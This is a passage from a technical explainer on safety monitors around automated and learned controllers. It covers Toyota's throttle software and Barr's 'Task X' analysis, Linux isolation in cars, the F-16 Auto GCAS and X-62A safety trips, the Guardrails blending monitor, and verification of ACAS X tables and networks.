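Officials were less careful. IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System* quotes Ray LaHood, then US transportation secretary, as saying there was no electronic cause, "Period." A senior NHTSA official thought drivers had most likely pressed the wrong pedal. The Motor Report's *Toyota US* gives the figures behind this view: in 35 of 58 crashes, either the driver had braked only partially or not at all, or the car had recorded no data. Including the crashes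 with no data weakens the argument, since there is no record of which pedal the driver pressed. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy critical of both investigations, complained that NHTSA had made it very hard for outsiders to check how the agencies reached their conclusions.

### Michael Barr's testimony and "Task X"

An Oklahoma jury heard a different account in October 2013. Jean Bookout had crashed a 2005 Camry in 2007, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, had died. Bookout and Schwarz's estate were among the plaintiffs (District Court of Oklahoma County, *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings*, 2013). Their software expert, Michael Barr, had studied Toyota's code with a team for about 18 months. His trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, set out the evidence.

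The main processor ran 24 tasks. One of them, "Task X" in the slides, read the accelerator pedal and wrote a throttle command into memory. A second task read the command and drove the motor. The operating system kept its records of the tasks in memory, and Barr argued that one flipped bit there could kill a task. If Task X died, the pedal would stop working, and the motor task would hold the throttle at the last command. If something then corrupted the command, the motor task would follow the corrupted value.

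Several safeguards should have caught this, but Barr found gaps in each. All five fail-safe modes were part of Task X, so they stopped when it died. A timer interrupt kept restarting the watchdog even after other tasks had died. The monitor chip had no independent information about what the driver wanted, so it could not tell a corrupted command from a real one. One check on the chip reacted only when the driver pressed or released the brake, so a driver who was already braking when the task died had to lift the foot completely off the brake to trigger it.

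In a vehicle test of Task X's death, a car set to cruise at 68 miles per hour passed 90, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds. The team also examined the effects of the death of each of the 24 tasks. Fifteen of the deaths went undetected in at least one vehicle test each, and the watchdog caught only one.

Barr also disputed some of what NASA had understood about the car:

| Feature of the 2005 Camry | NASA | Barr |
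|---|---|---|
| Backup copies of throttle variables | Present | Missing for the throttle command itself |
| Error correction in main memory | Present | Absent |
| Use of the *stack*, a memory area that corrupts other data if it overflows | Toyota had said 41 per cent, according to Barr | 94 per cent, before counting functions that call themselves |
| Monitor chip's source code | Not provided, according to Barr | Reviewed |

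Barr proposed that the monitor chip reset the main processor if the driver is braking and the throttle is not closing. The chip already had the inputs and memory for this. Barr said a driver at speed would barely notice the reset, so a false alarm would do little harm. A true E-Gas Level 2 might also have caught the fault, provided it read the pedal independently and kept running after Task X stopped.

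### The verdict and what remains unproved

The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $1.5 million each to Bookout and Schwarz's family. It also found that the company had acted with reckless disregard, but the parties settled before the jury could set punitive damages. Toyota later settled more than 250 other injury and death claims, according to Safety Research & Strategies. Companies settle for many reasons, so the number of settlements is weak evidence about the software.

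The tests are good evidence of what a Camry could do after Task X stopped running, but they don't show that the task stopped in Bookout's car. Barr acknowledged that nobody could identify the specific defect with certainty, partly because restarting the car erased the evidence. The case for a software failure was circumstantial. The car took longer to stop than it should have with a closed throttle, a witness described an alert driver using the brakes, and inspectors found no trapped pedal or mechanical fault. Because the trial was civil, the plaintiffs had to show only that their explanation was more likely than not.

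Toyota's expert replied that the throttle system had layers of protection and that the brake check was a deliberate fail-safe. Barr answered that a fail-safe shouldn't need the driver to act first. Nobody has established whether Task X ever stopped running on its own in a customer's car. Drivers sometimes press the wrong pedal, but NASA could not estimate how often this explains a surge.

An open throttle weakens the brakes, because it reduces the engine vacuum that powers their assistance, and pumping the pedal uses up the vacuum in reserve. NHTSA showed that a Camry with no power assistance and its throttle open to 35 degrees could still slow at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity if the driver pushed the pedal with 112 pounds of force. At that rate, a car would stop from 30 miles per hour in about 37 metres. If many drivers cannot or do not push with that much force, the hazard deserves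 a stricter integrity level than B.

A brake-throttle override, which closes the throttle when the driver brakes, helps against unintended acceleration whether the cause is software, a sensor or a floor mat. NHTSA proposed requiring one in 2012 (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Accelerator Control Systems*, 2019) but withdrew the proposal in 2019. According to the summary on GlobalSpec (2019), most manufacturers had already adopted the override, and the agency wanted to understand the safe design of vehicle electronics better before deciding on regulation.

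### Linux and neural networks in current vehicles

Many newer cars have a large computer that runs neural networks to turn camera images into steering and speed requests, and a small safety processor beside it. NVIDIA's Drive boards, for example, have paired a large NVIDIA chip with a microcontroller from Infineon's AURIX family. Like a Level 3 chip, the safety processor can detect missing, late or corrupted messages and trigger a simpler response.

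Carmakers often want Linux on the large computer because developers for it are easy to find. *Achieving ASIL B Qualified Linux while minimizing expectations from upstream kernel* (Stoppa, NVIDIA, 2025) explains why this is hard to reconcile with ISO 26262. The kernel, the core of the operating system, was not written from formal safety requirements, and a fault in one part of it can overwrite data in any other. Qualifying the whole kernel would be impractical, and updates would keep invalidating the qualification.

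NVIDIA therefore treats most of the kernel as a threat. It adds largely self-contained safety mechanisms and qualifies only those and the few kernel functions they depend on:

1. The mechanisms divide memory into pools, one for each integrity level.
2. Each thread (a running strand of a program) gets a memory map for its level. It can read data from a higher level, but the hardware blocks any attempt to write there.
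3. When a safety-related thread needs memory, the ordinary, unqualified memory manager chooses some. A small check then confirms that the memory comes from the right pool and that nothing else is using it.
4. Separate watchdogs track interrupts, threads and processes, so that none of them can stop unnoticed.

The third step resembles the sorted-list example in the first section, because a trusted program checks an untrusted program's result before that result can do harm. Engineers can test the mechanisms by deliberately causing interference and checking whether the system blocks or detects it. Barr's team tested the Camry in much the same way, but years after Toyota had sold it.

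The trusted computing base is still larger than a microcontroller's. It includes the memory-protection hardware, a compiler plug-in that inserts the checks, and a hypervisor, which runs beneath Linux and protects some of the processor's settings. Separation kernels such as seL4 offer a mathematical proof of isolation instead of test results. Stoppa's goal is also only to ensure that safety functions cannot stop *silently* for longer than a set time. If they do stop, something else must bring the car to rest. An engine can simply lose power, but a moving car needs working steering and brakes until it stops.

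None of this checks whether the neural network made a good decision. E-Gas Level 2 can check the torque because the pedal separately indicates what the driver wants. When a network requests the torque, Level 2 can confirm that the engine delivers the requested amount, but it has nothing to compare the request with. Toyota's monitor chip had the same problem after Task X stopped running. The E-Gas guidelines make the sender of an outside torque request responsible for its content, so that responsibility falls on the computer that runs the network. To check the request itself, a monitor needs another reference, such as the measured distance to the car ahead.

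## The F-16: ground-collision recovery and fixed limits around a learned pilot

A fighter jet's ground-collision monitor has an independent reference of this kind, because the terrain is fixed and already mapped. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map and pulls the aircraft up if the pilot doesn't do so in time. One modified F-16, the X-62A, has flown with two other monitors. Fixed limits from the 1990s protected it while neural networks were flying, and an experimental monitor called Guardrails mixed a human pilot's commands with safe ones.

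Auto GCAS addresses *controlled flight into terrain*, in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground, usually because they are disoriented or unconscious. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites Air Force figures that attribute 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the F-16 had already received six different warning systems without any change in the accident rate per flight hour. Unconscious pilots could not respond to warnings, and conscious pilots received so many that came too early that they ignored them or switched the systems off.

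### Predicting the pull-up

Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights. In flight, satellite and inertial navigation give the aircraft's position, and the software repeats a cycle that Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, sets out:

1. It scans the map around the aircraft's path and keeps only the highest point in each band of distance. This reduces the landscape to a two-dimensional profile.
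2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now. The prediction covers a short delay, a roll to wings level with a 5-g pull, and then a straight climb. (A pull of 5 g presses the pilot into the seat with five times normal weight.)
3. It compares the predicted path with the profile, after adding buffers for errors in both.
4. If the two meet, the flight-control computer performs the recovery and holds it until the aircraft is on course to clear the terrain.

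Auto GCAS checks whether the aircraft is in the safe set by simulating a single backup manoeuvre on board. Hobbs and colleagues explain that engineers can verify a fixed manoeuvre in advance, that it needs less computing in flight than a search for the best escape, and that pilots trust it because they are trained to fly the same manoeuvre.

A simplified calculation shows why the system works with time instead of a fixed minimum height. Suppose the aircraft dives towards flat ground at an angle γ and a constant speed *v*, spends a time *t* rolling level and then pulls *n* g. The height it loses is

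*vt* sin γ + (*v*² / *g*) × ln[(*n* − cos γ) / (*n* − 1)]

where *g* is the acceleration of gravity and ln is the natural logarithm. The first term covers the roll and the second the pull-up. For a speed of 200 metres per second (about 390 knots), a one-second roll and a 5-g pull, the results are:

| Dive angle | Height lost before the aircraft is level |
|---|---|
| 15° | 86 m |
| 30° | 234 m |
| 60° | 653 m |
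| 90° | 1,110 m |

A monitor that always pulled up at 653 metres would barely save a pilot in a 60-degree dive. In a 15-degree dive, it would take control about 11 seconds earlier than necessary. If engineers lowered the trigger altitude to suit shallow dives, the aircraft would crash in the steep dive. The F-22 programme nevertheless chose a preset altitude, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, keeping AFRL's recovery manoeuvres but dropping the terrain scan.

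Auto GCAS instead uses *available reaction time*, which is how much longer it could delay the recovery before the aircraft would scrape the ground. In the 60-degree dive above, the aircraft loses 173 metres of height every second, or 87 metres in half a second. The map has to be accurate, because if it shows the ground 40 metres too low, the system overestimates the available time by 0.23 seconds.

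On F-16s with digital flight computers, Auto GCAS was purely a software update. Earlier F-16s had analogue flight computers with no software to change, so AFRL developed digital processor cards and a new motherboard for them.

### The May 2016 rescue

In May 2016, a student pilot was turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g over the Arizona desert when the force drained the blood from his brain and he passed out. The aircraft went into a dive, and Hobbs and colleagues report that it fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds.

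His instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, was watching from another F-16. He called "two recover" over the radio ("two" was the student) as the student's aircraft passed 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. Neither the calls nor the cockpit warnings had any effect. Around the time of the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and began to pull up. It recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lockheed Martin says the student came round during the manoeuvre and pulled harder.

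O'Sullivan could not tell during the flight whether the student or the software had saved the aircraft. He found out afterward from the recording of the student's head-up display, Shapiro recounts in *Point of Recovery*. In this case, the warnings failed and the automatic recovery worked within a few seconds of each other, under the same conditions.

### Why the system waits until the last moment

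Auto GCAS had three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last because pilots can switch the system off, and it can prevent collisions only if they leave it on. Hobbs and colleagues cite a pilot who thought that a single false *fly-up*, an automatic pull-up with no collision coming, would probably lead pilots to switch it off. Fighter pilots also fly close to the ground on purpose, so an early intervention could ruin an attack run or break up a formation.

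In 1995, researchers ran a study to decide what counted as early. Pilots flew at the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, started a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort, then rated the timing and their anxiety. From the results, the researchers set a threshold of 1.5 seconds. If the system acts with less than 1.5 seconds available, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the intervention is not a nuisance.

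Auto GCAS annoys pilots if it activates with 1.5 seconds or more available to recover, and below zero it is too late. Burns said the team designed it to activate with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds available, which is too little time for a pilot to recover unaided but enough for the computer.

Pilots can narrow the margin further. A "norm" mode has buffers adequate for most flying, and a "min" mode shrinks them for very low flight, which gives up some protection. According to the U.S. Air Force, engineers adjusted the trajectory predictions and altitude buffers again after 2010 to widen the protection and reduce nuisance activations.

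"Do no harm" and "do not interfere" also create gaps in the protection. The automatic recovery must stay off during landing and aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, when its nose is too far above its direction of travel, and when a supporting system has failed. For example, if a faulty navigation unit reported that an upright aircraft was upside down, the recovery could roll it over and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore continuously checks the hardware and software it depends on.

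All of this assumes that the pilot wants to live. An off switch makes sense for a trained human, who is occasionally right when the map is wrong, but it violates Anderson's condition that the monitor be tamper-proof. If a neural network replaced the pilot, engineers would have to prevent it from operating the switch. They could also reconsider the 1.5 seconds, which was based on human comfort rather than aerodynamics.

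### Tests and rescues

The main test programme ended in autumn 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries, and Shapiro reports no failures. The U.S. Air Force's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (2010) gives the flying time as over 141 hours. On the last flight, a NASA pilot flew low through the desert and mountains of California to look for nuisance fly-ups. Charles Canney, a Lockheed engineer who had worked on the design since 1989, was on board. He saw dirt rising off the desert floor but no nuisance fly-ups.

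Those 1,670 recoveries without a failure would put the true failure rate below about 1 in 560, with 95 per cent confidence, if they were a fair sample of real emergencies. They were not quite, because the crews knew what was coming and, under Skoog's plan, simulated every run first. On smooth terrain, they were to start with at least 4 seconds of available reaction time and work down through 3 and 2 to 1.5, stopping earlier if they became uncomfortable. But the plan also covered speeds from 200 knots to the maximum, dives of up to 90 degrees and inverted flight, a wider range than most accidents would involve.

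The system's record in service partly answers the objection about staged tests. F-16s began to receive Auto GCAS in September 2014, and it made its first rescue that November, during a steep strafing attack. In December 2026, Tal Galaor, who heads Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, said it had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Lockheed Martin's page gives the same numbers. AFRL's undated page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably because it is older.

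Lockheed Martin helped develop the system and sells the aircraft, so it isn't a neutral source, but a case like the 2016 one leaves little doubt that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. The count of rescues also leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent. AFRL estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths from flight into terrain. Testing that estimate would require accident rates per flight hour for aircraft with and without the system.

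Accident data that left out flight hours had already delayed the programme once. Shapiro writes that the technology worked by the early 1990s, but that officials halted the programme because of a study of those data. When Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the case in 2003, he saw that the study had counted accidents without accounting for flying hours. After adding the hours, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated.

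Israel is to fit the system to its F-16s, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* (2026) reports that the US Navy will begin installing it on its Super Hornet and Growler jets.

### Two hundred limits around a neural network

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School in California has used for more than two decades to test new flight controls. Students and engineers can load experimental software that makes it handle like a different aircraft. Some of that software is bad, so the school relies on *safety trips*, which monitor over 200 limits that keep the aircraft within a safe operating envelope. When the aircraft approaches any limit, a trip disconnects the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot.

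The Air Current reports that engineers first proved this system in the late 1990s. In 2022, the X-62A received more computing power to run machine-learning models, and late that year the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, let such models fly it. The safety trips could stay unchanged, and did, because they check what the aircraft is doing. A limit on how hard it may turn is the same for a student's control law and a neural network. This is the clearest example so far of the claim by Hobbs and colleagues that a new controller does not require a new safety proof, although here a long test record, rather than a proof, supported the monitor.

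Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, flew as a safety pilot in the programme. He told The Air Current that a trip can be disconcerting, because the aircraft still seems to be getting into worse trouble for a moment before it slowly improves. A limit therefore has to be set well short of real danger, to leave the aircraft room to recover. Gray called the neural networks "completely unproven robots", yet the school rated every test flight with them as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

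The Air Combat Evolution programme trained neural networks to dogfight. In September 2023, one of them flew the X-62A in the first real dogfight between an AI and a human pilot, who flew an ordinary F-16. The networks progressed gradually from defensive manoeuvres to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*).

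The team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, or about 4,800 lines per flight. Every change would have needed new evidence under ordinary certification, which could not have kept up. The safety trips and the pilots on board let the team treat the neural networks as experimental.

The safety pilots could disconnect the AI independently, and Kohler reports that they never had to use their safety switch during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but Kohler's statement doesn't cover the automatic trips, which could have disconnected the AI without the pilots' switch, or the rest of the 21 flights.

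The humans served as a second monitor, able to notice dangers that no fixed limit described. They were also part of the backup action, since a human flew the aircraft after every trip. Simplex normally uses a simple program as the backup. A trained pilot can handle far more situations than such a program can, but the design then works only with an alert person on board. An uncrewed aircraft would need something else to take over after a trip.

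Human reactions are also slow at dogfighting distances. If 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed, the aircraft would have covered 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds. That would have left a pilot almost no time to notice that the AI was not turning away, press the switch and steer clear. Limits on an aircraft's own speed and loads can't keep it clear of another aircraft either, because a monitor needs the other aircraft's position to do that.

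In April 2026, an AI agent on the Air Force's X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the aircraft towards a real T-38 jet. Earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor data. The agent made 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler, 2026) describes a parallel test in which engineers installed another supplier's agent and tried out improved safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their operators.

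### Guardrails: blending instead of switching

A safety trip ends the experiment each time it acts, so tests that require flying near the aircraft's limits are repeatedly interrupted. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe a September 2024 test on the X-62A of Guardrails, a monitor that gradually reduces the pilot's influence as the aircraft approaches a limit and restores it as the aircraft moves away.

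The backup action is a level turn through 180 degrees, which takes the aircraft away from a forbidden zone without changing its height. Guardrails keeps simulating this turn from the aircraft's current state and finds the smallest margin to any limit along the way. It also checks that the turn would be complete by the end of the simulation. The result is a single number *h*, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The command that goes to the aircraft is then

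command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

with λ = *e*^(−β*h*) inside the safe set and λ = 1 at or beyond its edge. The constant β sets how sharply the backup takes over.

Suppose β is 0.01 per foot, the pilot commands 0.2 g to push the nose down towards a minimum altitude, and the backup turn requires 1.5 g. With a margin of 500 feet, λ is below 0.01 and the aircraft gets 0.21 g, so the pilot would hardly notice. At 100 feet, λ is 0.37 and the command is 0.63 × 0.2 + 0.37 × 1.5 = 0.68 g. With no margin left, the aircraft gets the backup's full 1.5 g.

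Singletary and colleagues give a theorem that an aircraft which obeys their model and starts inside the safe set never leaves it. To leave, the aircraft would have to cross the edge of the set, where λ is 1. There the pilot's command has no effect and the aircraft follows the backup turn, which by construction stays inside. The theorem requires the functions involved to change without sudden jumps, but it does not require the pilot to be sensible.

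Averaging two commands can still give odd results. The average of a hard left turn and a hard right turn is straight ahead, which may be where the forbidden zone is. The method handles this by raising λ as the margin shrinks, until the turn away dominates.

Blending gives smooth motion without solving an optimisation problem at every step. It also avoids calculating how *h* changes with each of the model's eight variables, a calculation that Singletary and colleagues identify as a main obstacle to using related methods on aircraft. But the blended command may not be the safe command closest to the pilot's.

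### What the pilots tried

Guardrails completed 14 test points in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. The pilots had instructions to try to break the limits:

- **Load factor.** This is the number of g on the aircraft. The permitted range was 0.2 to 4 g, and the pilot pulled hard on the stick to ask for far more.
- **Altitude.** The permitted band was 18,700 to 22,700 feet. Starting just under 21,000, the pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and then dive through the floor, and the aircraft stayed inside the band.
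- **Geofence.** This is a line on the map that the aircraft must not cross. Guardrails turned the aircraft parallel to the line, and for about 25 seconds it held that course while the pilot tried to roll towards the forbidden side.
- **Combinations.** In one test of about ten minutes, the pilot repeatedly attacked the geofence, the floor and the load limit together.

The aircraft never crossed a geofence or an altitude limit. In the altitude test, λ stayed below 1, so the pilot always kept some control. As a result, the aircraft bobbed up and down as λ rose and fell while the pilot tried to fly below the floor. A sharper λ would have reduced the motion, but the team preferred to leave the pilot more authority. Guardrails also began to act rather far from the floor, which Auto GCAS's designers would have called a nuisance.

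Singletary is chief executive of 3Laws, which develops safety software for robots, so he has an interest in a good result. Still, the account describes the faults fairly openly. The most instructive one concerns the load factor.

### A theorem about a model and the behaviour of an aircraft

The measured load factor went over its 4-g limit by fractions of a g, although the command never did. Guardrails did not use the safe set or the blending formula for this limit. It simply *clamped* the command, replacing anything above 4 with 4. In the team's model, that is enough. The model describes the load factor *N* as following the command *u* with a simple lag:

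rate of change of *N* = (*u* − *N*) / τ

where τ is a time constant. If *u* is never more than 4, then the right-hand side is zero or negative whenever *N* reaches 4, so *N* can't rise any further. The argument takes one line and has no gap in it.

The real aircraft overshot because its control surfaces and the machinery that moves them respond in a more complicated way than the lag equation describes. Many mechanical systems behave like a weight on a damped spring, which is a slightly more realistic model. With a typical damping ratio of 0.7, such a system overshoots a sudden change by about 5 per cent, so a jump from 1 to 4 g would peak at about 4.14 g. The proof about the lag equation would still be correct, but it would not apply to an aircraft that overshoots in this way.

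The excess was harmless, since the 4 g limit was chosen for the test and the student in 2016 had been pulling nearly 9 g. It would matter more if the limit were the load at which a wing fails. Singletary and colleagues suggest clamping the command a little below the limit, or using a better actuator model and treating the load factor like the other limits. The first remedy is simple and probably good enough, but the theorem doesn't give the size of the margin, which has to come from measurements on the real aircraft.

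The altitude and geofence results use the same model, and there the proof does use the safe set. The model treats the aircraft as a point, ignores wind, assumes the nose always points exactly where the aircraft is going, and has no equation for airspeed. On some test flights the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and Guardrails was not monitoring speed. A turn's radius grows with the square of the speed, so a 10 per cent error in speed makes the predicted radius wrong by about 20 per cent. The altitude and geofence limits held anyway, perhaps partly because Guardrails acted so early.

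Singletary and colleagues reply that drones and walking robots have stayed safe under much cruder models, and that theoretical work supports extending such guarantees to the full machine in a practical form. Hobbs and colleagues take the stricter view that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid once the real system differs significantly from that model. They recommend putting the uncertainty into the model, so that the proof covers every behaviour within a stated range. Engineers must then show by measurement that the aircraft stays within that range.

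Guardrails supervised a human pilot, not an AI, on all of these flights. Singletary and colleagues also present it as a monitor for AI controllers, and an AI controller can fly the X-62A, but they did not test that combination. The theorem applies to both kinds of pilot, but the flight evidence is less general because a neural network can send commands faster than a human can move a stick, and the simple lag equation is least accurate for rapid commands.

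## ACAS X: a collision-avoidance table too large for the aircraft's computer

Auto GCAS can rely on a stored map because the ground does not move, but a monitor that guards against mid-air collisions has to allow for what the other aircraft might do next. Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to succeed TCAS. ACAS Xa is for crewed aircraft and gives vertical advisories, while ACAS Xu is for unmanned aircraft and can also advise turns.

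Both versions try to prevent a *near mid-air collision*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) compares this space to a hockey puck around the aircraft. The rule is simple, but the logic that enforces it became too large for the computers on aircraft. Researchers therefore proposed putting neural networks inside the monitor itself.

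### From a decision problem to a table

The designers model an encounter as a *Markov decision process*, in which each action leads to various next states with known probabilities. A near-collision scores a large negative number and an alert a small one, which discourages needless alerts. Suppose a near-collision scores −1,000, an alert scores −1, and an alert to turn would cut the risk of a near-collision to 1 in 10,000. The alert then has an expected score of −1.1. If doing nothing carries a risk of 1 in 100, its expected score is −10, so the system alerts. If that risk is only 1 in 2,000, doing nothing scores −0.5, so the system does not alert.

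A computer on the ground works out such scores for every state in advance using *dynamic programming*, which starts from the end of the encounter and steps backwards. In flight, the aircraft's computer only has to look up the current state once a second and issue the advisory with the best score.

For horizontal advisories in ACAS Xu, a state has seven variables: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five advisories are "clear of conflict", which means no turn, and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The table has 120 million states with five scores each, or 600 million numbers, and takes up over 2 gigabytes, according to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018). The designers had already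 shrunk it 180-fold by removing states where the scores vary smoothly.

Older certified avionics would need a version below about 120 megabytes. Modern chips can hold 2 gigabytes, but Julian and colleagues point out that certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive. Memory is still a constraint. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) cites a current flight management computer with 512 megabytes of working memory.

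### Forty-five small networks

Julian and colleagues first trained one network to reproduce the whole table. Ordinary training minimises the average error in the scores, but the best two advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a tiny error can swap their order. The network matched the table's turning advisories only 72 to 74 per cent of the time. When the team put a heavier penalty on errors that favoured the wrong advisory, the network matched them 90 to 94 per cent of the time.

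That network needed only 2.4 megabytes but took 50 times as long as a table lookup. The team therefore used a separate network for each combination of nine values of the time to vertical separation and five previous advisories, which gave 45 networks with about 11,000 weights each. Only one network runs for any given state, so the speed matched the table's. Together, the networks were about the same size as the single network, a thousandth of the table's size. They would fit into the program storage of the STM32V8 microcontroller described earlier.

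In 10 million simulated encounters, aircraft using the table had 1.47 near-collisions per 10,000, and aircraft using the first set of 45 networks had 1.85. After two changes to the training, the networks' rate was 1.45. This is good evidence that the table and the networks perform similarly on average, but the difference is too small to show that the networks are safer.

The networks are still research prototypes. The published standards for ACAS Xa (2018) and ACAS Xu (2020) use tables, and so do fielded systems. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) describe the certified tables as the exact decision logic used in operation.

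### Proving where an advisory is safe

The table can also be wrong, because its designers traded some safety for fewer alerts and approximated continuous motion with a grid. Directly proving the whole table safe is impractical because the vertical version has half a trillion or more cases, according to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021).

Jeannin and colleagues instead derived the region in which each advisory is safe, then compared it with the table. For example, one advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, with an acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity. The lowest path that complies is a short curve followed by a straight climb. The advisory is safe if the intruder stays below or beside the puck all along that path, since every other compliant path is higher.

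For example, suppose both aircraft are level at the same height and closing at 800 feet per second. The lowest path takes about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet, so the intruder must start at least 4,900 feet away. If the pilot flies level for 5 seconds before reacting, the minimum distance grows to 8,900 feet.

The team used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that advisories inside these regions prevent near-collisions in their model. The proof treats speeds and accelerations as symbols, so it also covers later versions of the system that use different values. The team then checked the 648 billion state combinations in a development version of the table, which took about 8 days on a cluster with 480 processor cores.

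They counted a state as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the safety condition and another advisory would have passed. Of about 196 billion states with no earlier alert, roughly 15 billion were counterexamples. Many of these are harmless, because ACAS X is designed to start with a mild advisory and strengthen it if necessary. They therefore derived a looser condition that requires only that a later advisory can still prevent the near-collision. Between 32 million and 899 million states failed it, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations, which is at most 0.14 per cent of the table.

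In one counterexample to the stricter condition, the advisory creates the danger. An aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute towards an intruder that is 600 feet above it and descending at 1,500 feet per minute. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 200 feet per second. Without an advisory, the aircraft would climb through the intruder's altitude well before they met and pass about 560 feet above it. The table's advisory is "do not climb". If the pilot obeys by levelling off with an acceleration of a quarter of gravity, the aircraft gains only 68 more feet and the intruder passes 32 feet above it. The ACAS X developers had found the same fault in simulation and were correcting it.

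The comparison assumes perfect sensors and an intruder that never changes speed or direction. It also covers only the grid points, whereas the vertical system interpolates between them. Some counterexamples may not be dangerous even in the model, because the conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* extends the method to aircraft that make independent decisions. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) reuses the original proofs to verify an equivalent form of the model.

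### Checking the networks

The other line of proof examines the networks. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built a program that searches for any input that breaks a stated property. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Once the program fixes which units are on, the network reduces to a linear formula that standard methods can check. There are 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, about 2 followed by 90 zeros, but Reluplex avoids checking most of them by splitting a unit into on and off cases only when it has to. Often, splitting about a tenth of the units was enough to determine whether each of the others was on or off.

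The team tested ten properties, including these:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise a turn if the intruder is directly ahead (two versions) | 42 for each | Proved | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
| Advise "strong right" if the intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| Score "clear of conflict" well if the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
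| Never rank "clear of conflict" worst in similar conditions | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| Advise no strong turn if vertical separation is large | 1 | No answer | Timed out |
| After "weak left" with large vertical separation, advise only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

Katz and colleagues judged the 35 failures acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory. The last failure was a real discrepancy with the table. The proofs also have a small gap, because Reluplex used ordinary rounded arithmetic for speed and its checks on the rounding error do not guarantee that every answer is correct.

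Boniol and colleagues later tested the same ten properties on the tables, and four failed on at least one table. They also compared five of the networks with the tables. Agreement was 92 to 99 per cent where the right advisory was "clear of conflict", but only 57 to 70 per cent where the aircraft needed to turn. An average over all states would not show this gap, since most states need no turn. The tables Boniol's team used have about 450 million states in total, against 120 million in the one Julian's team compressed, so different versions may explain part of the mismatch.

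Even a network with all ten properties could steer an aircraft into a collision, because each property concerns a single advisory and a collision results from a series of them. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) therefore analyses the aircraft and the networks together. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, run this analysis backwards from every possible collision, computing which states could have led there one second earlier, then a second before that. They round each state to a grid before running the network, so the number of inputs to try is finite. If a chain of states leads back to two aircraft more than 10 nautical miles apart, the system has allowed a collision that it had time to prevent.

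Bak and Tran found such collisions in the original networks, without the rounding. They assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with advisories and an intruder that flies straight. The collisions are more serious because they occur even under these favourable assumptions, though such assumptions weaken a proof of safety. With tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, they were able to prove the rounded system safe.

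### Compression without errors

A *Safety Net* corrects the network instead of proving properties of it. Engineers run the network on every state in the grid and, wherever its answer is wrong, store the correction in a small table. In flight, the computer checks this table first and uses the network only if the state isn't listed. The combination is correct at every grid point, even if the network is poor.

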